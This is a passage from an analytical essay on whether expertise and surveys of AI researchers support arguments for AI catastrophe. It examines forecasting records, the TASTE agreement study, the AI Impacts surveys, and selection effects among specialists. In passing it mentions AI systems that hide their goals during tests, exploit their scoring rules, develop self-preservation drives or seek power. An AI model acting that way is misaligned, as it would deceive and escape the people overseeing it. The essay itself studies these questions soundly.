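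If forecasting skill helped people judge arguments about AI catastrophe, more accurate forecasters might be expected to lean one way on the long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of that risk. This is only weak evidence that the skill doesn't help. Many of the questions were about things like the price of hydrogen, and the participants were all fairly good forecasters, so their skill varied too little for even a real relationship to show up easily.

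Later results on AI progress are similar. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The experts could still be badly wrong. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Todd notes that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Mistakes about speed matter for Carlsmith's claim that powerful systems will be possible by 2070, but they provide little evidence about who is right on whether those systems will resist control.

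AI forecasting systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that researchers still need to learn how the systems' performance declines on less ordinary ones, such as how one party's victory in an election would change the chance of a stock market crash. Each of Carlsmith's claims after the first is conditional in this way, and nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition is never met.

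### Muehlhauser's search for the relevant experts

In *Is my view contrarian?*, Muehlhauser (2014) ran into these gaps when he tried to find out whether experts agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would most likely have extremely bad long-term effects. AGI means AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. A survey of the 100 most cited authors in AI suggested that they were less pessimistic. But Muehlhauser's impression was that such people knew a lot about current methods, particularly in their own subfields, and had seldom thought or read much about long-term effects.

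The alternative was to ask "AGI impact experts", but no qualification identifies them. The most likely candidates, among whom Muehlhauser included himself, knew the arguments and evidence well. But none had an unusually good record of predicting the long-term effects of AI or, as far as Muehlhauser knew, short-term political or technological developments. They might also have entered the field because they already agreed with its conclusions.

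Muehlhauser calls people of this kind "scholastic experts" and contrasts them with experts in the sense of "reliably superior performance on representative tasks". A scholar of chess openings may know the name and history of every line and still lose to a strong club player. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, define expertise partly by superior and reproducible performance, but note that some researchers identify experts by asking their peers, who judge by credentials or reputation. In chess, performance and peer judgment mostly identify the same people because everyone can see who wins, but in a field without visible results, a reputation can rest entirely on scholarship.

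Muehlhauser considered avoiding the problem by asking what a broad group of generally trustworthy people would think if they had the relevant evidence, an idea adapted from Nick Beckstead. This raises new difficulties, such as choosing those people and guessing what they would conclude. Where there was no obvious and reliable group of experts, Muehlhauser would stop looking for a consensus and remain quite uncertain how unusual the opinion was. Muehlhauser also wanted superforecasters to start work on long-range questions as soon as possible, to begin building a record. The 2022 tournament was a step towards this, but its next batch of answers is not due until 2030.

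### When experience produces good judgement

Research on experts in other fields helps explain why a record is so hard to build. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, set out to explain why psychologists who studied thinking had a high opinion of experts and those who studied decisions did not. The first group had looked at fields such as physics, whose subject matter stays the same, and the second had looked mainly at fields concerned with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology. Shanteau concluded that competence depends heavily on the task. Experts tend to judge well when problems are predictable and repetitive, when they can break them into parts, and when they find out afterwards whether they were right.

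Kahneman and Klein (2009) came to a similar view in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, though Kahneman had studied errors of judgement and Klein the skill of experienced professionals. They concluded that people can trust an expert's intuition when the environment is regular enough to learn from and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. The environment can be regular even if outcomes are uncertain. A good poker player often loses a hand, but some moves reliably improve the odds, and players can learn which. Firefighting and medicine are fairly regular in this sense, but long-term political forecasting is too irregular for practice to make intuition trustworthy.

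Machine learning researchers often get good feedback on their daily work, because they can soon measure whether a change to how a system trains has improved it. Nobody gets such feedback on arguments for catastrophe. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of the century at 10 per cent and another puts it at 1 per cent, and both spread the risk evenly over the years. Ten years without a catastrophe would lower the odds that the first person is right rather than the second by only about 1.3 per cent, so a career is too short to learn from experience which estimate is better.

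Smaller failures can provide some feedback. A researcher who predicts which systems will learn to exploit their scoring rules can check the predictions within months. Nobody knows whether skill at this carries over to systems that can outwit their makers. Good behaviour in tests may also be misleading if a system hides its goals.

Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and people can also judge an argument by working through it. A mathematician can find a mistake in a proof, and a philosopher can find a gap in an argument, without outside feedback. So the lack of feedback is a good reason to distrust anyone's hunch that the risk is 2 per cent or 50 per cent, but a weaker reason to distrust someone who points to a particular gap in the reasoning. However, the alignment and instrumental arguments also have factual premises about systems that do not yet exist, and careful analysis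 alone cannot establish those premises.

### The dispute over who counts

Yampolskiy thinks safety researchers have the relevant expertise. Most AI researchers specialise in a branch such as computer vision, and Yampolskiy sees no reason why that should make them experts on safety. Someone who knows everything about cement is not necessarily an expert on where to put emergency exits, though both subjects have to do with buildings. Yampolskiy also rejects the complaint that many leading safety researchers do not write code, because people can understand the danger of a pandemic from biological weapons without working in a laboratory.

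The cement example shows that skill in machine learning is not automatically skill in judging safety, but it does not show that safety researchers have that second skill. People who plan emergency exits can learn from fires and evacuation drills, and cancer doctors, Yampolskiy's other comparison, see which patients recover. The laboratory example has a similar weakness, because someone who has grown viruses will have a better idea of how hard it is to make a dangerous one, and so of how likely the pandemic is.

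Yampolskiy is not entirely consistent about whose opinion matters. To show a broad consensus on AI risk, *AI Risk Skepticism* cites open letters that thousands of leading practitioners signed, but many of the signatories were presumably the wrong experts by Yampolskiy's own standard. A more serious problem for the expertise test is the claim that sharp people will find it hard to study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced. Anyone who treats being convinced as a sign of having understood will find that acceptance rises with understanding, however good or bad the argument is. A fair test has to count as experts people like Thorstad, who has studied the instrumental argument closely enough to publish detailed objections to it.

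Some critics suspect that the field already selects for agreement. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a community that grew out of concern for humanity's long-term survival and out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. According to the paper, career advice, web forums, forecasting and research all help sustain the community, and its members turn shared moral views into technical and political recommendations. One participant in a discussion titled *Large epistemological concerns I should maybe have about EA* suggested that this community is the largest expert group on AI catastrophe more or less by default, because others have thought about the subject so much less. A shared outlook is not in itself a mistake, but if the community's members do share an error, the lack of feedback makes it hard for them to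 discover it.

Since 2014 the community has acquired some track record. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) recalls attending an effective altruism conference in 2015 and then publishing an article that criticised the movement's interest in AI. Several people Matthews met there went on to bet their careers on AI becoming enormously important. Matthews now considers the criticism a mistake, but notes that these people disagreed about how dangerous AI was and still do. They deserve credit for a prediction that most institutions missed. However, it is close to a single prediction, no matter how many people made it, and both the alignment argument and the instrumental argument assume it will come true. Foreseeing highly intelligent systems in 2015 does not demonstrate skill at judging what such systems would do.

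### How far safety researchers agree

If safety researchers had a reliable skill, different researchers should usually reach the same judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether they do. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Each proposal went to four researchers, who scored it from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences between proposals with those of the other pair, who had not been part of that discussion. Chance alone would give 50 per cent agreement.

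| Preferences compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence only, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence only, after discussion | 68% |
| The final 92 pairs of proposals | 77% |

Baig and colleagues use the last figure as the standard for human experts, but it comes from easier cases. They kept only pairs in which one researcher felt strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. Over the whole set, agreement was hardly better than chance.

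A reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. Recordings of the discussions show that 17 per cent of disagreements arose because someone had misread the text. More time would help with those, but it might not help with the 23 per cent that came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would carry over to new situations, or the 21 per cent that came from weighing importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. Arguments about catastrophe depend on similar expectations about future systems, so there is little reason to expect more agreement about them.

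Even high agreement would not show that the researchers were right. Baig and colleagues say openly that human judgement has to stand in for the truth here, because nobody has an independent measure of which proposal is better. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two researchers each pick it with probability p, independently of one another. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

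agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 77 per cent then fits a p of 0.87, but it fits a p of 0.13 equally well. Low agreement does not rule out skill either, since researchers who were each right 62 per cent of the time would agree on only 53 per cent of pairs. The researchers' judgements are also unlikely to be independent, because all ten came from one fellowship programme and one research centre. If they had all learned there to overrate the same technique, they would agree about it every time while being wrong.

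## What surveys show about knowledge and concern

Several teams have asked AI researchers how worried they are about AI risk, and also how well they know the subject or how long they have worked in AI. Nearly all of these surveys compare different people at one time, so they can show whether concern varies with expertise but not whether learning changed anyone's mind. Concern is higher among researchers who know the literature on AI risk or have thought a lot about it, but about the same or slightly lower among those with more technical experience.

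### Familiarity with safety concepts

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About 10 per cent took part, which gave 111 respondents. They rated their familiarity with eight terms on a five-point scale, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Four terms came from machine learning, including logistic regression and Markov random fields. The other four came from AI safety:

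- the alignment problem
- instrumental convergence
- scalable oversight, meaning ways to keep control of systems that are becoming more capable than the people supervising them
- coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed

Because the two sets of ratings are separate, readers can compare argument familiarity with technical AI knowledge in the same people.

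Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence agreed less that catastrophic risks from AI are "generally overstated", with a correlation of −0.23. Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of the rest. People who knew instrumental convergence were also less likely than others to expect future AIs to be tools without goals of their own (29 per cent compared with 41 per cent).

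The trend reversed for the machine learning terms, with which the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar. Applied to these 111 people, the expertise test would support the arguments if expertise were measured by familiarity with safety concepts, and would count against them, less strongly, if it were measured by familiarity with machine learning.

Neither set of terms is an ideal measure. Markov random fields were more central to the subject before deep learning became dominant, so an engineer who trains today's largest models may never have needed them. The safety terms are used largely by people who are already worried, so a sceptic might understand the instrumental argument without knowing that its central idea is called instrumental convergence. 63 per cent of respondents had at most heard of the term, yet 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control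 will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, so at least 14 per cent accepted something like the idea despite having at most heard its name. The ratings are also self-reported, and nobody checked whether people who claimed to know a concept could explain it.

### How much the study can support

Field concludes that unfamiliarity with safety concepts "strongly correlated" with low concern, but a correlation of −0.23 is weak and accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. With 111 respondents, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.40 to −0.05. Eight terms and nine statements give 72 possible correlations, and three or four of those would look statistically significant by chance if none were real.

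At least 37 per cent of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, although the abstract says only 21 per cent had "heard of" it. The detailed results show that 21 per cent knew it fairly well or better and another 16 per cent knew a little about it. The total may be much higher, because some of the remaining 63 per cent had heard the term but knew nothing more.

The safety researchers in the sample differ sharply from everyone else on some statements. These are average answers, where 1 means "strongly disagree" and 5 means "strongly agree":

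| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

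The first column is based on very few people's answers. All nine of the safety researchers' published averages are multiples of one seventh (1.86 is 13/7, for example, and 1.29 is 9/7), which suggests that about seven people answered. The chart of respondents' careers suggests a similar number. Field labels it as covering 111 people, but its percentages only fit a total of 86, of whom eight were safety researchers. Most of them came from the fellowship programme under which Field ran the survey.

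These few safety researchers could account for a good part of the difference over switching AIs off. The published percentages are consistent with 4 of the 26 people who knew scalable oversight agreeing with the statement, and 35 of the 85 who did not know it. If seven safety researchers averaged 1.29, their answers add up to 9, so none of them can have agreed. They probably all knew scalable oversight. If so, without them, 4 of the remaining 19 people who knew it agreed, or 21 per cent, compared with 41 per cent of those who did not. A gap that large in groups of this size would arise by chance roughly one time in ten.

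On average, the groups hardly differ on the statement about self-preservation drives, which comes closest to the middle steps of the instrumental argument. Safety researchers differ from the other groups on whether people could switch off a misbehaving system and whether AGI is too distant to matter. They were also more inclined to think that existing methods could produce AGI (an average of 3.57, against 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for industry). Some of their greater concern may therefore come from a different forecast of AI progress rather than a higher opinion of the arguments. The wording of the self-preservation statement complicates this a little, because the full version says the drives will "spontaneously" emerge. Someone who accepts the instrumental argument might object to that word because they think the drives follow from having a goal.

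General questions about concern are a poor guide to what people think of an argument. In the same survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that these risks are overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. Someone who thinks the risk is real but smaller than the strongest warnings suggest can consistently hold both views. That person would look either worried or dismissive in a survey that included only one of the two questions.

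### The reading test

Field also tried to change people's minds. Each respondent read one of four texts, chosen at random, and rated the nine statements again:

- an excerpt from Stuart Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", which explains the alignment argument
- an excerpt from Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a warning that draws mainly on other technologies
- an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", a dramatic account of where AI could be within a few years
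- a news article from *WIRED* about preventing the malicious use of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor human extinction and served as a control

Respondents were slightly more concerned on average after reading the texts, but neither the overall shift nor the differences between the texts were statistically significant. They found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. Field takes the small effects as a sign that the experts hold firm worldviews, and suggests that some may have been defensive.

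The result is too imprecise to support much of a conclusion. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. Comparing final answers between two groups of that size would reliably detect only a true difference of about a full point or more on the five-point scale. Measuring how far each person's answer moved would be more sensitive, but it could still miss a shift of a quarter of a point, which is as much as most people would expect from five minutes' reading. Three of the four texts also included little reasoning in support of the alignment argument. Several readers complained about extrapolating from graphs of past progress, which is an objection to a forecast and not to the reasoning about goals and shutdown.

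### Researchers who have thought more about the subject

AI Impacts has run much larger surveys. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, it contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading conference, and 738 responded. Many questions concerned "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that its long-run effect on humanity would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". A quarter of respondents gave 0 per cent, and 48 per cent gave at least 10 per cent.

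In the 2022 data, researchers who had thought more about high-level machine intelligence or its social effects were more supportive of safety research and more likely to put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more. Researchers with five years' experience or less were more worried than those with more experience. But results for small subgroups in this survey can mislead. Academics gave higher estimates than people in industry when asked about extinction from AI in general, but lower ones when asked about extinction through loss of control. Only about 150 people answered each question, so this reversal may well be noise.

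In October 2023 the team repeated the exercise with 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading venues, about 15 per cent of those they reached. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the full analysis and compares people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" with people who had thought "little" or "very little". When asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the first group gave a median of 9 per cent and the second 5 per cent, a difference of 0.63 in log-odds.

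Another of their tables seems to show a far larger difference. It covers the question about the overall effects of high-level machine intelligence:

| Share giving more than a 10% chance to... | Little thought (621 people) | A lot of thought (1,113 people) |
|---|---|---|
| an extremely good outcome | 68% | 41% |
| an extremely bad outcome | 34% | 71% |

These figures, in which the share giving more than 10 per cent to an extremely bad outcome doubles with thought (a rise of 1.56 in log-odds), cannot be right. If 71 per cent of the more thoughtful group gave more than 10 per cent, that group's median must be above 10 per cent, but Grace and colleagues report it elsewhere as 5 per cent. The two groups together would also have 58 per cent of their members above 10 per cent, but only 38 per cent of all respondents gave 10 per cent or more. The 2024 preprint of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and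 colleagues, contains the same conflict.

The most likely explanation is that somebody swapped the two figures in the right-hand column. The share expecting a serious chance of disaster would then be 34 per cent among those who had thought little and 41 per cent among those who had thought a lot, which averages about 38 per cent, as it should. The rise would be 0.30 in log-odds instead of 1.56. This is only an inference, but anyone can check it against the anonymised data, which are public. It would be unwise to quote the 71 per cent figure until somebody has done so.

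If the correction is right, people who have thought more about the subject tend to give higher probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. The reported medians are consistent with this. People who had thought more gave an extremely good outcome a median probability of 15 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for people who had thought less. So the trend looks more like growing belief that AI will change the world a great deal, for better or worse, than growing acceptance of an argument for catastrophe.

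"Thought" is also a loose measure of familiarity with the arguments. Someone can worry about killer robots for years without reading a paper on the instrumental argument. Grace and colleagues add that people may think a lot about AI's effects because they are already concerned, which would be a selection effect.

### Seniority and technical experience

Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference. Among all respondents, 57.8 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those with at least 10,000 citations, it was 56.3 per cent. The share was lower among people who had worked longer in their current field, at 54.4 per cent for those with at least five years, 51.4 per cent for those with at least ten and 48.0 per cent for those with at least twenty.

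That decline is modest but steady, and it fits the 2022 finding that newer researchers were more worried. The comparison probably understates the decline, because the figure for all respondents includes the veterans. But people with twenty years in a field are also older and trained when AI could do very little. Those who saw several waves of excitement come to nothing might discount warnings about powerful AI for that reason alone, and it is hard to tell from a survey whether they do so out of good judgment or habit.

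The next table puts the main trends together. A positive change means more concern among the more expert group.

| Measure of expertise | Measure of concern | Less expert | More expert | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows scalable oversight (Field) | Does not agree that we can always turn AIs off | 59% | 85% | +1.37 |
| Has thought a lot about the subject (Grace and colleagues) | Median probability of extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 9% | +0.63 |
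| Has 10,000 or more citations (Grace and colleagues) | Gives at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome | 57.8% (everyone) | 56.3% | −0.06 |
| Has 20 or more years in the field (Grace and colleagues) | Gives at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome | 57.8% (everyone) | 48.0% | −0.39 |

The directions of the trends are easier to compare than their sizes, because the second row measures a typical person's probability and the others measure shares of people. The more expert group in the first row also has only 26 people. Still, in two quite different surveys, the trend is positive for knowledge of the subject and flat or negative for technical experience. Under the formula for evidential strength, the weight each trend deserves depends on the skill and biases that come with that kind of expertise.

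### The effect of wording

In 2022 AI Impacts asked two random groups different versions of the extinction question. One group's median estimate of the chance that AI advances would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 5 per cent. The other group's median estimate of the chance that this would happen through human inability to control AI was 10 per cent. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more probable. AI Impacts suggests that the result could be noise, or that the more specific story may have seemed more believable. The doubling is a shift of 0.75 in log-odds, slightly more than the difference between the answers of people who had thought a lot about the subject and those of people who had not.

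The 2023 survey had many more respondents and showed the same pattern, but more weakly. Grace and colleagues report that 47 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance in answer to the general question, and 51 per cent did so in answer to the question about control. When the general question was limited to the next 100 years, the figure was 41 per cent.

Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of AI progress. On average, respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Carlsmith's argument concerns the period up to 2070, a year that falls between those dates. The same researchers could therefore seem to accept or reject the argument's first claim, depending on which question they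 got.

Wording effects damage the expertise test less than they seem to. If a question's wording raises everyone's log-odds equally, the effect cancels out when we compare two groups who answered that question, but not when we compare one survey's experts with another survey's novices. Wording could also distort comparisons within a survey if experts are harder to sway than novices, as Grace and colleagues think their respondents may be.

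### Answers about a particular argument

The AI Impacts surveys also included a question about one argument, which respondents read in a summary by Stuart Russell. The summary combines the alignment argument with the instrumental argument and compares the danger to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

AI Impacts reports that in 2022, 4 per cent of respondents said this was not a real problem, 14 per cent said it was not an important one, 24 per cent called it moderately important, and 58 per cent called it very important or among the most important in the field. In 2023, 54 per cent gave one of those last two answers. Respondents in both years rated the problem as more important than researchers had in 2016.

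So most researchers do not dismiss the arguments. But respondents who agreed that an argument "points at an important problem" did not necessarily think it was sound, because some may have had only small failures in mind. In the 2022 survey, 40 per cent of respondents said that working on this problem at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and 27 per cent said it was more valuable. The answers also do not show which of the two arguments people found convincing, because Russell's summary combines them.

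They may have been more doubtful about the instrumental argument. In 2023, about 650 respondents judged how likely it was that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Only "take actions to attain power" had a median answer below "even chance". Grace and colleagues note that this trait is key to a prominent argument that AI could cause human extinction.

The published results break down predictions about outcomes by seniority and by how much people had thought about the subject, but they don't break down the answers about Russell's argument in this way. Breaking those answers down by amount of thought would be more useful for the expertise test than anything in the table of trends.

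Researchers seem to expect knowledge to reduce concern. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers to what extent people's worries about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55 per cent of them said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Misunderstandings may explain many of the public's worries. But the researchers who had thought most about the subject gave higher estimates of the chance of extinction, which does not fit easily with the expectation that knowledge reduces concern.

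As AI researchers learned more about AI, they also came to expect powerful AI sooner but, on average, to fear it slightly less. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, their forecast date for machines that can do every task came forward by 13 years. The share of respondents giving at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48 to 38 per cent, and the average estimate of that chance fell from 14 to 9 per cent.

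### Should researchers be asked to forecast at all?

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, criticize the 2023 survey for treating researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and asking them to put probabilities on human extinction. They argue that this approach reveals very little about how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

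In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed researchers who had recently published AI papers. They received 4,260 usable responses, with a response rate of 7.6 per cent. The most common answer to the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" was malicious use (10.6 per cent), followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). Existential risk accounted for 3.4 per cent of answers. O'Donovan and colleagues infer that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal" technology and not as a potential superintelligence.

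The 3.4 per cent depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0 per cent), "advanced AI" (2.0 per cent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 per cent) as separate categories. Adding these to the 3.4 per cent gives at most 10.4 per cent, about the same as malicious use, although one answer could fall into several categories and some of those worries may have been mild. Merging malicious use with misuse would also raise the figure for malicious use.

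The figure does not contradict the AI Impacts surveys either. A researcher who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction may still name misinformation as the biggest worry, because it is already happening. Asking people for their single biggest worry measures what is on their minds, but gives little evidence of whether they accept an argument.

The objection is a reasonable criticism of the forecasts. Grace and colleagues largely concede it, writing that their respondents are experts in AI research and not in forecasting, and that wording effects count against the accuracy of the answers. But it is unfair to say that probabilities hide disagreement. The 2023 figures show plenty of it, and 64 per cent of respondents gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2026 study, found something similar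 among 272 experts who answered in repeated rounds. Their median ratings of expected harm clustered around "substantial", but they disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were. Simply asking them for their main worry would not have revealed that disagreement.

O'Donovan and colleagues also note, more importantly for the expertise test, that sociologists of technology expect the people closest to a technology to be less certain about it than people one step removed. If that is true of AI, and most outsiders put the chance of catastrophe near zero, insiders would give higher figures just because they are less certain. There would then be a trend in favour of the arguments even if no insider had found them convincing. This could describe the people in the 2023 survey who had thought more about AI, since they gave higher chances to very good outcomes as well as to extinction.

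The open answers also suggest that concern depends on believing that AGI will be built, which the arguments take for granted. Among researchers who thought AGI was inevitable, 5 per cent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who did not. The second group was more likely to worry about hype (10 per cent against 2). Like the safety researchers in Field's sample, the group more worried about AI risk differed from the rest over what will be built, which is a separate question from how a highly intelligent system would behave.

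### Researchers and the public

Most AI researchers have at least some training in the subject, so comparing them with the public covers a much wider range of technical knowledge than comparing them with one another. Researchers are clearly more positive about AI in general. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9 per cent of them thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 per cent of the public in a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics. The researchers' figure is lower by 1.37 in log-odds, which happens to be the same size as the difference Field found with knowledge of scalable oversight, but in the opposite direction.

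The researchers and the British public differed mainly over benefits. Fewer than 1 per cent of the researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36 per cent of the public. From a list of possible harms, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The researchers answered a year later than the public. They came from 92 countries, but O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences between those in Britain and those elsewhere.

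A survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, had similar results. About 41 per cent of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, nearly twice the share among the public (21 per cent). Scientists were also far more likely to be simply positive (21 per cent, against 4 per cent of the public). Many of the scientists who are optimistic about AI also see serious risks in it, so their optimism does not mean they judge it to be safe.

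In 2025, the Pew Research Center also compared the American public with 1,013 people it classed as AI experts. The experts were more optimistic, but both groups wanted more regulation. Pew asked how people felt about AI's impact on various aspects of society and about who should govern it. Those answers are not comparable with estimates of the probability of extinction, and they do not show whether anyone accepts the instrumental argument.

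Concern may not rise or fall steadily with experience. Grace and colleagues compare their results with a 2023 Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, in which the third of American voters who had tried AI were generally less concerned than those who had not. The AI researchers in their survey, who had far more experience than either group, were about as concerned as the voters who had never tried it. The comparison is rough because the questions differed in severity, but it gives reason not to assume that a trend from novices to casual users continues among experts.

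Only a few comparisons have used nearly the same question about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the 2023 survey's question for the audience at a Harvard University event. Before the event, the audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent for the researchers in the 2023 survey. If this gap showed that concern falls with expertise, it would count heavily against the arguments. However, people who give up an evening to hear about AI risk are hardly typical novices, and some may know the arguments better than the researchers do. The audience also chose from ranges instead of typing a number and answered more than two years later, and their question added the condition that AI development continued "unimpeded".

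The format of the answer may matter more than any of this. In a separate study that Grace and colleagues cite, members of the public with college degrees gave estimates of the existential risk from AI that were lower by almost a factor of a million when the question came with examples of very unlikely events and their odds. That is a shift of about 13 in log-odds, more than nine times the largest difference in the table of trends.

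## Whether people become experts because they already agree

The expertise test assumes that experts differ from novices because of what they have learned. But people's existing beliefs affect which speciality they choose. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 students accept the instrumental argument. If 20 per cent of them specialise in AI risk, compared with 1 per cent of the other 9,000, there will be 200 specialists who accept the argument and 90 who reject it. Acceptance would be 10 per cent among students and 69 per cent among specialists without anyone having changed their mind, whether or not the argument was sound.

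The odds of acceptance are 1 to 9 among the students and 20 to 9 among the specialists. Students who accept the argument are 20 times as likely to specialise, so selection multiplies the odds by 20, which adds 3.0 in log-odds. If people who accept the argument are half as likely as others to stay in the field, the odds halve, and if they are also half as likely to answer a survey, the odds among its respondents halve again. These effects are all part of δ, the bias term in the model of how acceptance changes with expertise. Even mild selection can outweigh a modest effect of insight. If accepting the argument only doubles the chance of specialising, selection adds 0.69 in log-odds, more than the 0.5 that expertise contributed in the model's worked example.

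### Philosophers of religion

Academic philosophy has a real gap of the same size. The 2009 PhilPapers survey asked 931 philosophers about thirty standard questions, including whether God exists. De Cruz (2018) reports in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* that 72.3 per cent of the 47 specialists in philosophy of religion were theists, compared with 11.6 per cent of the other philosophers, a difference of 3.0 in log-odds. In the 2020 survey, 69.5 per cent of the specialists accepted or leaned towards theism, according to the essay *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, while about 67 per cent of all philosophers accepted or leaned towards atheism.

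Someone who trusted the expertise test would take this as strong support for the arguments for God's existence. Soon after the first survey, the blog What's Wrong with the World (2009) presented this interpretation, that the people who have studied the arguments in depth, and so understand them best, are far more likely to find them convincing. It expected atheists to reply that people who already believed in God for other reasons had entered the speciality in large numbers.

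Muehlhauser, an atheist, preferred the second explanation. In *Is my view contrarian?* he argued that people who don't believe in God seldom spend a career on obscure arguments about God's existence, so nearly all the theists in the field were theists before they knew the arguments. He also pointed out that most scholars who specialise in the existence of Allah, like most who specialise in Yahweh, believe that the god they study is the one true God. Deferring to specialists would therefore support conflicting claims. Muehlhauser considered consulting philosophers and physicists in general instead, who are mostly atheists, but admitted that choosing experts this way was getting rather ad hoc.

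The 2009 figures show how much selection his explanation requires. About 136 of the 931 philosophers were theists, and 34 of those (25 per cent) specialised in philosophy of religion. Of the other 795, 13 (1.6 per cent) did. If nobody changed their mind, theists must have been about 15 times as likely as other philosophers to choose the subject. A difference that large is easy to believe, because the subject matters so much more to some people than to others.

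De Cruz collected better evidence by asking 139 philosophers of religion why they had chosen the field and whether their beliefs had changed. Nearly 44 per cent cited their religious upbringing or identity as a reason. A third cited an interest in the philosophical questions, and only 7 per cent wanted to defend or spread their views. Seventeen had moved from belief to non-belief, often as undergraduates, and thirteen had moved the other way.

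Of the 33 who were atheists or agnostics when they answered, 12 had once been believers. Of the 85 theists, only 11 had once been atheists or agnostics. This could give the impression that study leads people away from God. But there were far more believers to begin with, as anyone can see by working backwards from these figures and assuming that nobody else switched:

| Original position | Number | Changed sides | Share who changed |
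|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 86 | 12 | 14% |
| Atheist or agnostic | 32 | 11 | 34% |

By this measure non-believers were more than twice as likely to change sides. The groups are small, though, so the difference may not be reliable. Nor would it prove that study leads people towards God, because atheists who choose to study God may be unusually open to persuasion. The overall result is clearer, because the number of believers only fell from 86 to 85. The changes of mind almost exactly cancelled out, and nearly all of the specialists' theism was there before they specialised.

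The survey reached only people who were still in the field, so it would have missed a student who lost her faith over David Hume's criticisms of religion and then lost interest in the subject. The answers also rely on memory, and De Cruz warns that philosophers like to think of themselves as guided by argument and may play down other influences.

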